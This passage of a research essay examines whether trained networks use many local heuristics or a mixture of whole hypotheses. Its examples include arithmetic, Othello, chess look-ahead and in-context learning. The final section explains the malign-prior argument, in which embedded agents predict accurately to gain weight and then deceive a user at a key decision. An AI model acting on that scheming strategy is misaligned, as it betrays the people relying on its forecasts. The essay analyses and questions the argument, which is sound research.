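| Longer numbers | Fails | Fails without a larger dial | Works, with gradually more slips |

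Even the first two rows don't clearly distinguish rules from dials. A bag with strong rules for last digits and weak rules for size would also make errors of 10. A parity rule covers half of all answers, so removing it would have much the same effect as removing the 2-dial. The two readings differ most on range rules, each of which applies to only one part of the number line.

A better test could remove every sum with a result from 150 to 180 from the training text but leave those numbers in other contexts. If the model adds with dials that it learned from other sums, it should still get the missing ones right. If it relies on separate range rules, it should do noticeably worse on them, because it never saw the sums it needed to learn the rule for that range. Removing every relevant sum from web text would be difficult, but a smaller model trained on selected text could provide a first answer.

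The known parts are fragments under either reading. A 10-dial pointing to 5 leaves 20 possible answers between 0 and 198, as does the rule "the answer ends in 5". An algorithm would explain why the dials fit together, but no single dial would determine the answer. But Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that one model may use several methods. If Llama contained a complete Clock adder and another complete method, and each could solve the problems with the other removed, they would pass the first test for whole hypotheses. Nobody appears to have isolated two such adders in a language model.

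## Do networks rely on many local rules outside arithmetic?

Board games are a good place to look for local rules outside arithmetic because researchers know a game's complete rules and can check every position by computer. They have examined two game-playing transformers especially closely. One predicts Othello moves and looks much like the bag of heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues described. The other plays chess and seems to compute what will happen several moves ahead.

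### Tracking the board in Othello

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change color. Othello-GPT is an eight-layer transformer with 25 million parameters that predicts the next move from only the list of moves so far. Its training games consisted of random legal moves, so it had to learn which moves are legal rather than which are good.

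*Emergent World Representations* (2022), which introduced the model, reports that the model's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. The rate was 0.02% on openings that never occurred in training, so the model can't simply be recalling games. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that the total probability it gives to illegal moves rises late in the game, to about 7% by move 58.

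OthelloGPT first computes what is on each square, then uses this internal board to find the legal moves. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier work in which linear classifiers read the state of the squares from the middle layers with over 99% accuracy. Editing the internal board also changed the predicted moves. But a network could carry out either step with a compact algorithm or with many separate rules. Four researchers who investigated this in 2024 guessed that OthelloGPT used separate rules.

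*How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours* describes one rule from the first stage. If a player has just placed a disc on A4, and B4 and C4 are both occupied, the network shifts its estimate of B4, C4 and D4 towards that player. This is correct when the new disc traps the discs on B4 and C4 against one on D4. But the rule doesn't check the colors on B4 and C4, so it sometimes fires by mistake. The network then takes longer to settle on the state of these squares, but later layers correct the errors.

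The 2024 team also tracked how the network's estimates for all 64 squares changed from layer to layer. The estimates often rose and then fell, as one would expect if many unreliable rules were pushing them in different directions. The team hypothesized that the network computes the board using many similar rules, but they traced only this one color rule in full.

### Neurons that detect legal moves

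There is more evidence for separate rules in the second stage. For example, G1 is a legal move if it is empty, F1 and E1 hold the opponent's discs, and D1 holds one of the player's own. There are 1,036 patterns like this, 15 to 18 for each square. The 2024 team looked for neurons that fire when the board contains any one of a group of patterns that make the same square legal.

They scored each neuron by its F1, which combines two rates. Precision is the share of the neuron's firings that are correct, and recall is the share of the relevant boards on which it fires. F1 is their harmonic mean:

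F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose that 1,000 boards contain a pattern from the group, and the neuron fires on 990 of them and on 5 boards that don't. Its precision is 0.995, its recall is 0.99 and its F1 is 0.992. Plain accuracy would be misleading because most patterns are rare, so a neuron that never fired would be right most of the time.

In layers 4 to 6 (the layers are numbered 0 to 7), neurons devoted to a single move detected 75.2% of the 1,036 patterns with an F1 above 0.99. With a threshold of 0.9 and no restriction on the neurons, the figure was 90.6%. Each single-move neuron handles only part of the task, since it can indicate that G1, for example, is legal, but not whether other squares are.

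Removing a pattern neuron in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of its move by an average of 1.5 percentage points and changed the probabilities of other squares by only 0.03 points. In the last layer, removing one raised the probability of its move by an average of 15 points, so these neurons suppress legal moves. The team suspects that this suppression evens out the probabilities of legal moves. After training on random play, the model should give every legal move the same probability, but a move that is legal along two lines might get twice as much support from the earlier layers.

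Other neurons fire according to the move number. They may help the model rule out corners early in the game, when nobody can play there yet.

### Could the Othello rules be an algorithm?

The 2024 team acknowledged that the model might also contain a single compact algorithm. The pattern neurons could themselves count as one under the earlier test of whether a short description generates all the local rules. All 1,036 patterns follow from one description: start from an empty square, go in any of eight directions past one to six opposing discs, and end on one of the player's own discs. Checking them all in parallel would correctly find the legal moves. The A4 rule looks more like a real heuristic because it leaves out a condition and is sometimes wrong.

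A more systematic method for tracking the board might not fit into eight layers. The obvious procedure updates the board after each move, which takes up to 60 steps, each depending on the one before. A transformer can't run one component repeatedly on its own output during a single prediction. If it finishes working out a board at one layer, earlier layers can't use that board to process the next move. Rough rules applied in parallel, with later layers correcting their mistakes, may be close to the best that a network with this architecture can do.

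Singh and colleagues, who include two of the 2024 researchers, found that rules for single neurons explain only part of the model. They fitted a decision tree, a short series of questions about the board, to every neuron. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. The model still predicted legal moves accurately when the trees' outputs replaced those neurons, but did much worse when the neurons were removed. This suggests that the trees capture most of what these neurons do. However, more than half of the layer's neurons don't fit a simple rule.

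They also tested whether the neurons for one pattern affect only that pattern. For each of 48 squares away from the center, they removed the neurons that matched one pattern, such as a diagonal. The probability of a move to that square fell by 6.2 percentage points when that pattern made the move legal, and by 3.1 points when a different line did. It fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of cases where the pattern made the move legal and 8% of cases where a different line did. So the move usually kept at least a tenth of its probability even without the neurons that supposedly detect it. Singh and colleagues conclude that other mechanisms, probably spread over many neurons, also contribute.

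### Look-ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is the strongest chess engine based on a neural network. In normal play, the network guides a search program that explores many continuations. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, by Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, studied the network without the search program. The network has 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and it chooses a move in a single pass, so any look-ahead has to happen inside it. It keeps a separate running total for each square of the board, so researchers can test what it stores for each square.

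To find positions where look-ahead was likely, Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved but a weaker network didn't. In one of their puzzles, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White moves a rook to h4 for checkmate. If Leela looks ahead, what it stores at h4 should affect whether it plays the knight move.

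For each puzzle, the researchers looked for a small change to the board that affected Leela's move but barely affected the weaker network's. They then used activation patching, copying the activity at one square from the changed board into the original. In layer 10, patching the destination of the third move (h4 in the example) reduced the odds of the correct first move by enough to turn a probability of 50% into 13%. Apart from this square, the changed square and the first move's destination, no square had an effect larger than the equivalent of a fall from 50% to 37%.

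One attention head carries information from the destination of the third move back to that of the first. Its attention pattern consists of 4,096 numbers. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting only the number for this connection to zero had an effect equivalent to a fall from 50% to 18% or lower. Setting the other 4,095 to zero had a much smaller effect. A simple classifier could also read the third move from the network's activity with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random parameters.

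These results are hard to explain with a set of rules that each add to a move's score based on the current board. But the results don't show that the network uses a general search procedure. Jenner and colleagues didn't identify the exact algorithm, and the effects were weaker when Black's reply wasn't a capture on the square White had just moved to.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found some evidence that Leela looks ahead as far as the seventh move, counting both players' moves. The same head seems to respond to a pattern of captures whether the pattern occurs on moves 1 to 3, 3 to 5 or 5 to 7, which suggests a mechanism that the network can reuse. Cruz also studied positions in which Leela was about equally likely to play either of two moves. Disrupting the third move of one line often made Leela favor the first move of the other,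 as expected if the network compares the two lines. However, different heads matter in different kinds of position, and some respond mainly to checkmates. Cruz couldn't determine whether Leela's behavior is real planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

The chess network Leela sometimes ranks the correct move first in an intermediate layer but then outputs a different one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, decoded a move after every layer and found 8,648 puzzles where this happened. The signs of look-ahead were still present in these puzzles, and in 63% of them the correct move still ranked first just before the last feed-forward layer. The final output was usually a quieter move, whereas 87% of the solutions involved a sacrifice.

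The researchers suspected that a learned preference for safe play was overriding the look-ahead. When they changed the network's activity so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. But on a general set of puzzles, the same change also let it solve 34% of those that no layer had originally solved. Part of the improvement may therefore come from making Leela play more aggressively on puzzles that reward aggression, rather than from recovering a solution it had already computed. Even so, the override shows that look-ahead and rules of thumb can exist in the same network and favor different moves.

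### Acronyms and sports

Language models also build some answers from parts they compute in parallel. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) gave an 18-layer model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and the model completed the acronym with "DAG". Because "DAG" is a single token, the model had to get all three letters right at once.

They traced the answer through features, as Lindsey and colleagues did for addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The word "Digital" activates features for a D in the first position, "Analytics" activates features for an A in the second, and "Group" activates features for a G in the third. Each set of features directly raises the logit of "DAG". Many tokens fit any one set, but only "DAG" fits all three, much as 158 was the only answer that satisfied every rule in the arithmetic example.

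The model adds up the letters' separate effects, but it also combines some letters step by step before the output. The D and A features feed a set of features for "DA" followed by any letter, and other features support the whole of "DAG". Suppressing the features for either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the "DA" features. The method takes the attention patterns as given, so it doesn't explain how the model finds the right word for each letter. A general procedure could be doing that.

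The same model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball" through two routes. One starts from "plays" and "sport" and raises the logits of basketball, football and other sports. The other starts from the name and favors basketball over football. Suppressing either route greatly reduced support for the answer but had relatively little effect on the other route, so the two work largely in parallel.

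### Planetary orbits

Planets' orbits follow from one compact law, so we might expect a network that predicts them well to learn that law. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on simulated orbits from 10 million solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999.

Vafa and colleagues then trained the model further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. By Newton's law, this force is proportional to m_1m_2/r², where m_1 and m_2 are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. For each of five samples of solar systems, they used a program to search for a formula that matched the model's force predictions. It found five different formulas, all wrong. One depended on only one of the masses and not on distance. When a model received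 the true masses, positions and velocities as input, the same search recovered Newton's law.

Vafa and colleagues' experiment is good evidence that the transformer didn't learn Newton's law in a form it could reuse, but weaker evidence that it predicts orbits with a collection of separate rules. They conclude that the transformer behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. But a formula search could easily return a different formula each time if the transformer's force predictions were simply poor, because the search would partly fit their errors.

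The model could also have used a different compact method, predicting a planet's path by fitting an ellipse to its past positions. This works because each simulated planet moves in an ellipse, as Johannes Kepler described before Newton. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trained transformers on a simplified version of the task. They replaced Vafa and colleagues' 7,000 separate tokens for each coordinate with continuous numbers, so that the model didn't have to learn which positions are close together.

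When the model was given the last 100 positions, linear classifiers could recover the shape of the ellipse from it almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998), but the forces less accurately (about 0.9). When it was given only the last two, they recovered the forces almost perfectly (about 0.999) and the ellipse less accurately (about 0.9). Two positions are enough to calculate the next one from the force, but they provide little data for fitting an ellipse. The classifiers show what information is present in the model, not how the model uses it. Still, the results suggest that a network can fail to learn the expected law because it has learned a different general method.

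### When do connected computations appear?

Separate rules work well when the parts of a problem don't depend on one another. In Othello, whether a move to G1 is legal along a row doesn't depend on whether it is legal along a diagonal, so a network can check the two independently and still be exactly right. In chess, a knight sacrifice looks like a mistake until one considers the reply and the move after that. Rules based only on the current board will often reject it, so a network that learns to solve such puzzles is more likely to connect the steps.

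The network also needs enough layers to carry out the connected steps. Three to seven chess moves may fit into Leela's 15 layers, but 60 successive board updates don't fit into Othello-GPT's eight. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) tests this kind of limit by having models decide whether a route exists between two points in a graph. Models relied more on a heuristic when their training examples included many points too far apart for them to trace the route. Removing those examples made them rely more on a general algorithm.

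The training data also matter in other ways. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) found an accurate internal street map in a model trained on random routes through Manhattan, and showed that the model used it to navigate. Cao and colleagues cite a finding that an Othello model trained on championship games may predict different moves for the same board depending on how the game reached it, unlike a model trained on random games. Expert games probably cover a narrower range of positions, which would let a model succeed with rules that hold only for familiar sequences.

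Some of the contrast between Othello and chess probably comes from how researchers chose their examples. The Othello studies used ordinary positions from random games, while Jenner and colleagues removed every puzzle that a weaker network could solve. Leela may handle many ordinary chess positions with simple rules and look ahead mainly when those rules aren't enough.

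## When does a network behave like a mixture of whole hypotheses?

In a Bayesian mixture, a hypothesis that predicts well gains influence over every later prediction. Nothing found so far in image classifiers, arithmetic circuits or game-playing networks clearly works this way. The best evidence that a network can work this way comes from in-context learning, where a language model learns a task from examples in its prompt without changing its parameters. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a prompt that states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then stops after "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish".

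### Inferring the task from the prompt

Xie and colleagues suppose that every training document has a hidden concept that governs how its text continues. A short biography, for instance, usually goes from a name to a nationality to an occupation. To predict the next word well, a model has to work out the concept from the text so far. Its forecast is then

p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

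where the sum runs over all the concepts. This is the formula for a Bayesian mixture, with the concepts as whole hypotheses and the prompt as the evidence. If every example is four times as likely under the right concept as under a rival, five examples favor the right one by 1,024 to 1.

Prompts don't look much like training documents, since a real biography wouldn't jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues proved that the mixture still converges on the best answer as the number of examples grows, if the evidence in each example outweighs the error caused by these jumps. The proof assumes that the model has learned the distribution of its training text exactly, so it describes an ideal predictor of that text, not how a network might compute the forecast.

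They also trained small networks on artificial text generated from five concepts. The networks answered more accurately when the prompt had more examples or longer ones. In-context learning failed when the training text contained only one concept, and also when the prompts came from five new concepts. Both failures fit the theory, because there is nothing to infer when the mixture has only one concept, and a mixture can't give weight to a concept it doesn't contain. But accuracy varied by 10 to 40 percentage points when the same four examples came in a different order, which would make no difference to a Bayesian who treated the examples as independent.

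For large language models the evidence is mixed. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites one study that finds in-context learning consistent with Bayesian inference and another that finds it isn't, because language models violate the martingale property. This property means that a forecaster can't expect its forecast to rise or fall on average. Suppose a Bayesian gives a coin a 60% chance of heads and would raise this to 65% after seeing heads. After seeing tails, the forecast must fall to 52.5% to keep the average at 60%, since 0.6 × 65% + 0.4 × 52.5% = 60%.

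### From memorized tasks to new ones

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) tested the Bayesian account on a problem where the ideal prediction can be calculated. Each task was a hidden list of eight coefficients, w. The prompt contained up to 16 examples of an input x and an output y = w·x + noise, and the transformer had to predict the output for each new input. The training data came from a fixed set of tasks, whose size ranged from a handful to about a million.

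There are two ideal predictors for this problem. One considers only the tasks in the training set. It averages their coefficients, weighting task i by

exp(−(sum of squared errors so far) / 2σ²)

where σ² is the variance of the noise, here 0.25. If two tasks have total squared errors of 1 and 2, the first gets e², or about 7.4, times as much weight. The other ideal predictor assumes that the coefficients could be any numbers drawn from a Gaussian distribution. Its forecast is the same as that of ridge regression, a standard method that fits coefficients to the examples while penalizing large ones.

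With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer closely matched the predictor that considers only those tasks, doing well on them and badly on new ones. As the number of tasks grew, its predictions moved towards ridge regression. Training on more data per task brought the transformer closer to the training-task predictor below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, and closer to ridge regression above it. Above the threshold, the transformer moved towards ridge regression even though the training-task predictor would have had a lower training loss.

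Raventós and colleagues call this behavior non-Bayesian, because an ideal Bayesian who knew the training tasks would never move away from them. But ridge regression is also Bayesian, with a broader prior, so the dispute is partly about which prior to attribute to the network. The threshold also depends on the network. It was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks for a smaller transformer, and a stronger penalty on large parameters lowered it for the original transformer.

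### A weighted blend of two predictors

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, found that a blend of two such predictors could describe transformers at most stages of training. Their memorizing predictor averages over the tasks in the training set, and their generalizing predictor averages over every task of the same kind.

They studied three problems: linear regression, a classification task, and predicting the next ball drawn from an urn. In a simplified version of the urn problem, suppose the training set contained only two urns, one 20% red and the other 80% red, and the prompt shows three red balls and one blue. The memorizing predictor gives the 80% urn 16 times the probability of the 20% urn, so it gives red a probability of 0.765. The generalizing predictor starts with all proportions equally likely, so it gives red a probability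 of (3 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 0.667. The gap can be larger on a new urn. After 60 red and 40 blue balls, the memorizing predictor assigns almost all its probability to the 80% urn and gives red 0.80, while the generalizing predictor gives 0.60.

In all three problems, training on more tasks moved the transformer towards the generalizing predictor. With an intermediate number of tasks, it first behaved like the generalizing predictor and then, with more training, like the memorizing one.

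Wurgaft and colleagues explain both patterns as the behavior of a Bayesian learner choosing between the two predictors during training. They write the forecast as

w × memorizing forecast + (1 − w) × generalizing forecast

where w = 1/(1 + e^(−η)) and

η = γN^(1−α) ΔL − ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β)

N is the amount of training, and ΔL is how much lower the memorizing predictor's average loss is on the training tasks. The first term measures the evidence for memorizing. It grows more slowly than N because networks learn less from each example than an ideal learner would. K_M and K_G measure the complexity of the two predictors. Wurgaft and colleagues estimated them by compressing each predictor's code and data as far as standard compression programs could. The memorizing predictor has to store every task, so its complexity rises with the number of tasks.

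In an invented example, the complexity term is 20 and the evidence term is 0.1√N. After 10,000 training steps, η is 10 − 20 = −10 and almost all the weight is on the generalizing predictor. After 40,000 steps, η is zero and each predictor has half the weight. After 90,000 steps, η is 10 and almost all the weight is on the memorizing predictor. If more tasks doubled the complexity term to 40, the crossover would come at 160,000 steps, four times as late. Under the formula, the time to the crossover therefore rises more than proportionally with complexity. Wurgaft and colleagues found a disproportionate rise as they added tasks.

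The formula has three free parameters, α, β and γ. For each problem, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted these to some of the checkpoints from 11 training runs, then used them to predict the transformer's outputs at the other checkpoints too. They repeated this with different network widths, prompt lengths and task sizes. On average, the formula explained 97% of the variation in the transformer's outputs in linear regression and agreed with 92% of its answers in classification. For the urns, the average rank correlation was 0.97. An earlier method that fitted the blend separately for each combination of checkpoint and number of tasks would have needed over 900 parameters in many of the same comparisons.

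The fit has several limits. Wurgaft and colleagues chose problems in which two predictors account for most of the behavior, and they left out the earliest part of training, when other predictors do better. They fitted the formula to prompts from the training tasks, not new ones. In one experiment, the last two crossovers came later than predicted.

A less obvious limit is that w depends on the amount of training and the number of tasks, but not on the prompt. A full Bayesian would also update w during the prompt. If it started with even weights and saw 100 balls from the 60% urn, it would shift almost all the weight to the generalizing predictor, because the memorizing one would have done badly. In the formula, evidence from the prompt shifts weight among the urns that the memorizing predictor considers, but not between the two predictors.

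### Belief states

If a network keeps track of several hypotheses, it might be possible to read the weight it gives each one from its internal activity. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) looked for such weights in transformers trained on random processes with hidden states.

One of their examples is a process that repeats the pattern 0, 1, random bit. An observer who doesn't know where the pattern started gives each of the three positions a probability of one third. If the first symbol is a 1, it was either the fixed 1 or the random bit. The fixed 1 is twice as likely, so the observer expects a random bit next with probability 2/3 and the fixed 0 with probability 1/3. If the second symbol is also a 1, it must be the random bit, so the observer knows a 0 comes next. The observer's belief state is the three probabilities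 at any given moment.

For a different process with three hidden states, the possible belief states form a fractal when plotted in a triangle. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on that process and fitted a linear map from its 64-number running total to the correct belief state. The fractal appeared in the mapped points, developing gradually during training. It remained when they fitted the map to 20% of the data and tested it on the rest, but disappeared when they shuffled the belief states among the inputs.

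Another process had 36 belief states, several of which gave the same forecast for the next symbol. The distances between the transformer's internal representations matched the distances between belief states (R² = 0.95) much better than they matched the distances between next-symbol forecasts (R² = 0.31), so the transformer kept more information than its next forecast required. The information about belief states was spread over several layers.

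These networks therefore keep more than the blended answer. Each hidden state implies a forecast of everything that follows, so the belief state is a set of weights on whole hypotheses. However, these hypotheses are only about which hidden state a single known process is in, and each process had just three to five such states. Shai and colleagues didn't test whether the transformer uses these weights to do Bayesian updates. They expect the full belief state for natural language to be too large to fit in the running total, so a model would have to compress it.

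### Swapping one hypothesis for another

In the more recent *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) intervened directly on the weights of two-layer transformers. They trained the networks on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. A network can again succeed by memorizing the chains or by estimating the transition probabilities from the prompt alone.

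They traced a different circuit for each strategy. In the generalizing circuit, the first attention layer records the state before each position. The second finds earlier occurrences of the current state and averages what followed them. In the memorizing circuit, the second attention layer instead averages information about all the neighboring pairs in the sequence, producing a list of numbers, called a task vector, that identifies the chain. The last feed-forward layer combines this vector with the current state to predict the next state.

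Gibson and colleagues then ran the network on a sequence from chain A but inserted the task vector from a chain B sequence. The network predicted according to chain B. Results from linear classifiers also suggested that the vector encodes how probable each stored chain is, not the transition frequencies in the prompt.

This comes closer to passing all three tests for whole hypotheses than anything found in arithmetic. Each chain gives a complete forecast, different chains disagree, and evidence in the prompt changes which chain governs later predictions. But the chains share one set of components. A single decoder can act like any of them, and Gibson and colleagues didn't find a separate predictor for each.

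With fewer than about 94 chains, the network went on to memorize them. With more, it generalized first, and for up to an estimated 7,000 chains it would later switch to memorizing. Gibson and colleagues attribute the lower threshold to a race between the generalizing and memorizing circuits. Slowing the growth of the generalizing circuit roughly doubled this threshold, and giving the network each chain's identity, which speeds up memorizing, raised it tenfold.

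To explain the race, Gibson and colleagues suppose that the network's prediction is a weighted mixture of the two circuits' predictions. Under this assumption, training shifts weight to whichever circuit predicts better, and the circuit with more weight also learns faster. The experiments fit this explanation, but Gibson and colleagues did not measure the weights.

### Matching a mixture and containing one

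A network can produce the same outputs as a mixture without running any of the mixture's members. In the urn example, (red + 1)/(total + 2) is exactly the average forecast over all possible urns, weighted by the evidence. A network that computes this formula would match an infinite mixture without representing any individual urn. Ridge regression likewise averages over infinitely many sets of coefficients in one calculation.

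A blend of memorizing and generalizing can also be produced in more than one way. After three red balls and one blue, weighting the two predictors equally gives a probability of 0.716 that the next ball is red. A network could produce this number by running both predictors and averaging their outputs, or by doing a single calculation with a prior between theirs. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted only outputs, so their results are consistent with either mechanism. They acknowledge that they can't explain how a transformer would weight the two solutions.

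An experiment could test whether the network runs both predictors or does a single calculation. It would need a checkpoint where the fitted weights are about even, and a way to find the components that serve each predictor. If the network runs both, disabling the memorizing components should move the forecast from 0.716 to 0.667, and disabling the generalizing ones should move it to 0.765. On every other prompt, including prompts from new urns, disabling one predictor's components should likewise leave the other predictor's forecast. Changing whatever sets the weights should move the forecast smoothly between the two values. If there is only one calculation, removing parts of it should usually just make the forecasts worse.

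Nobody appears to have published this test. Gibson and colleagues' transplant is the closest, but it switches between chains within the memorizing strategy. There is also some reason to doubt that their network could run two complete circuits side by side, because both need the second attention layer, which has to focus on a few matching positions for one strategy and spread over the whole sequence for the other. And the outputs don't show which circuit the network used. Gibson and colleagues built a simplified network that could only average over the whole sequence, and it still learned to generalize to new chains if its task vector was large enough and it trained on enough chains.

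### A mixture over which hypotheses?

All these mixtures are much narrower than the idealized mixture over every possible program. Xie and colleagues' networks inferred only concepts from their training text. The memorizing predictor covers only the training tasks, and the generalizing predictor covers only tasks of one kind, such as all linear functions with eight coefficients. Wurgaft and colleagues borrow the idealized mixture's preference for short programs but apply it to just two candidates, which they specified themselves.

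In *From SLT to AIT*, Bushnaq (2025) compares a mixture over programs with a mixture over all parameter settings of a neural network. In both cases, the mixture's total error is at most that of any one member plus a penalty for how hard that member is to specify. For a network, the penalty depends on the share of parameter settings that behave almost the same way as that member. If one setting in a million implements a function, the penalty is about 20 bits, the same as for a 20-bit program.

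It is an open question whether the two mixtures favor the same hypotheses. Bushnaq thinks a mixture over programs can probably do nearly as well as one over networks, but doubts that the reverse holds for every architecture. The bound also applies to an average over many networks. Ordinary training produces only one, and the bound doesn't imply that this network contains a mixture.

### Addition modulo a prime

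Small networks trained on modular addition are an intermediate case, because each part gives a complete answer but the parts don't compete. Addition modulo 113 works like a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 20 is 7. Networks trained on such problems learn periodic solutions. *Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026) credits this finding to Nanda and colleagues (2023) and McCracken and colleagues (2025).

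In its idealized form, the solution uses several frequencies. Frequency k gives each candidate answer c the score

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

The right answer scores 1. Because 113 is prime, no other answer from 0 to 112 makes the angle a whole number of turns, so any single frequency from 1 to 112 is enough to rank the right answer first. A single dial in a language model can leave answers tied. For example, a dial with a period of 10 gives 5 and 15 the same score.

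The right answer scores highest, but only by about 0.0015, because the two best wrong answers are just 1/113 of a turn away and score cos(2π/113), or 0.9985. To make the right answer ten times as probable as either of them, the network would have to multiply the scores by about 1,500 before applying softmax. Without that scaling, slight noise would change the answer.

Adding the scores from several frequencies helps because each frequency gives high scores to different wrong answers. For frequency 14, the highest-scoring wrong answers are 8 above and 8 below the right one, since 14 × 8 = 112. Frequency 35 gives those answers a score of −0.99, almost the lowest possible. The table shows the gap in total score between the right answer and the best wrong one.

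| Frequencies | Margin |
|---|---|
| 14 | 0.0015 |
| 14, 35 | 0.045 |
| 14, 35, 41 | 0.67 |
| 14, 35, 41, 42 | 0.76 |
| 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 | 2.41 |

With all five, the right answer is already about eleven times as probable as the best wrong one without any multiplying.

In exact arithmetic, then, each frequency passes the first test for whole hypotheses because it can answer every problem with the others removed. But the frequencies never disagree about which answer is best, so they fail the second test. Their scores also add up as logits, not as probabilities, and in this solution no frequency gains weight by predicting well. Like the thinned networks in dropout, they are complete predictors of the same thing. If a network still answers correctly after one part is removed, that is therefore weak evidence that it contains rival hypotheses. For example, removing frequency 52 from the five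 reduces the margin from 2.41 to 0.76, but the right answer still comes first.

Language models may not use periodic parts as heavily. Juan and colleagues found 22 directions in the residual stream of Gemma 4 12B that control its answers to addition and subtraction problems. Swapping the 11 most periodic directions produced only 23% of the effect of swapping all 22, compared with 84% in a similar test on Llama 3.1 8B.

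## What does this mean for the argument that a predictor may contain a malign hypothesis?

In 2016, Christiano argued that programs containing agents would hold much of the weight in the Solomonoff predictor, an idealized mixture in which every program is a hypothesis and each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. He argued that these agents would predict accurately until a wrong prediction served their purposes. Such a hypothesis is called malign. In the original argument, the malign component is always a whole hypothesis, and several steps depend on that.

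### Agents inside short programs

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, by Mark Xu, sets out the steps of the argument. The Solomonoff prior weights programs by length and ignores running time, so a short program that needs trillions of years outweighs a slightly longer one that finishes at once. Short programs can also produce very complicated results. The Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule, takes only a few bytes to write. Xu guesses that about 16 bytes could specify the game, a starting pattern from which intelligent life evolves, and a rule for reading symbols off the grid, though he allows for anything from 10 to 1,000 bytes.

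The agents that evolve there might work out that their universe is simple enough to have a large weight in someone else's Solomonoff predictor. They might also guess which cells the predictor reads. If they control those cells, they control one hypothesis in the mixture. To gain influence, they simulate the user's world and output accurate predictions. When the user faces an important decision, the agents output whatever prediction leads the user to the choice the agents want.

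Suppose an honest program and a scheming one have made the same predictions so far, and the schemer's program is two bits shorter. It then has 80% of the weight and the honest program has 20%. On the important question, the honest program gives the true answer a probability of 0.99 and the schemer gives it 0.01. The mixture gives it

0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.206

Once the true answer is known, the schemer's weight falls to about 4%, but the user has already made the decision. If the schemer's program had instead been ten bits longer than the honest one, the mixture would have given the true answer a probability of 0.989. The argument therefore depends on which program is shorter.

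Xu argues that a program that predicts well and then turns malign doesn't need extra length, compared with one that just predicts well, to specify when to switch. The program specifies only a simple universe, and the agents in it decide when to deceive.

Xu also suggests why the agents might have an advantage. An honest program has to pick out one data stream from everything in its universe, such as the feed from a particular camera. The agents need to consider only the streams that people feed into a suitable version of the Solomonoff predictor. Xu guesses that somewhere between one in a million and one in a billion universes have such a predictor in use. If only one decision in a thousand is worth influencing, the agents can narrow the search by another factor of 1,000. Together these factors give the agents the same advantage as making their program 30 to 40 bits shorter.

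### Doubts about the idealized case

All these numbers are guesses, and people who have studied the argument disagree about whether it works even for the Solomonoff predictor. *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?* (nostalgebraist, 2024) points out that no program can compute the Solomonoff prior, so agents inside a program can't use it or exactly simulate anyone who does. They would have to predict the user's behavior approximately, which might be good enough but makes the scheme less reliable.

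In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth (2025) says he used to think that if a sound predictor gave such agents much weight, it would be right to do so. He changed his mind because the Solomonoff predictor isn't built on the assumption that it is part of the world it predicts. Its prior doesn't favor data from a sensor on an inhabited planet over data from the inside of a star. A hypothesis in which the agents target only decision-makers explains why the data comes from such a sensor with little added complexity, which gives the hypothesis an advantage that may be unwarranted.

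Still, Wyeth lists many conditions that the agents' universe must meet. It must be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early and provide enormous computing power, and its inhabitants must care a great deal about other universes. He guesses that the prior "probably isn't malign" in practice.

### What the argument assumes about the parts

To apply the argument directly to the parts of one trained network, one would need a part with three properties:

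1. It is a competent predictor by itself, so it has a forecast to corrupt.
2. It earns weight as a unit, so being right about ordinary questions gives it influence over important ones.
3. It can change its own forecast while the other parts keep theirs.

A rule that raises the logits of answers ending in 8 has none of these properties. It leaves 100 of the answers from 0 to 999 tied, so it doesn't make a complete forecast that could be corrupted. Training may strengthen the rule when it helps with subtraction, but that doesn't give it influence over unrelated questions. Some arithmetic neurons also affect other tasks, such as the addition neurons that Llama reuses for calendar questions. They affect those answers because the same calculation is useful there, not because training has given them more weight in general.

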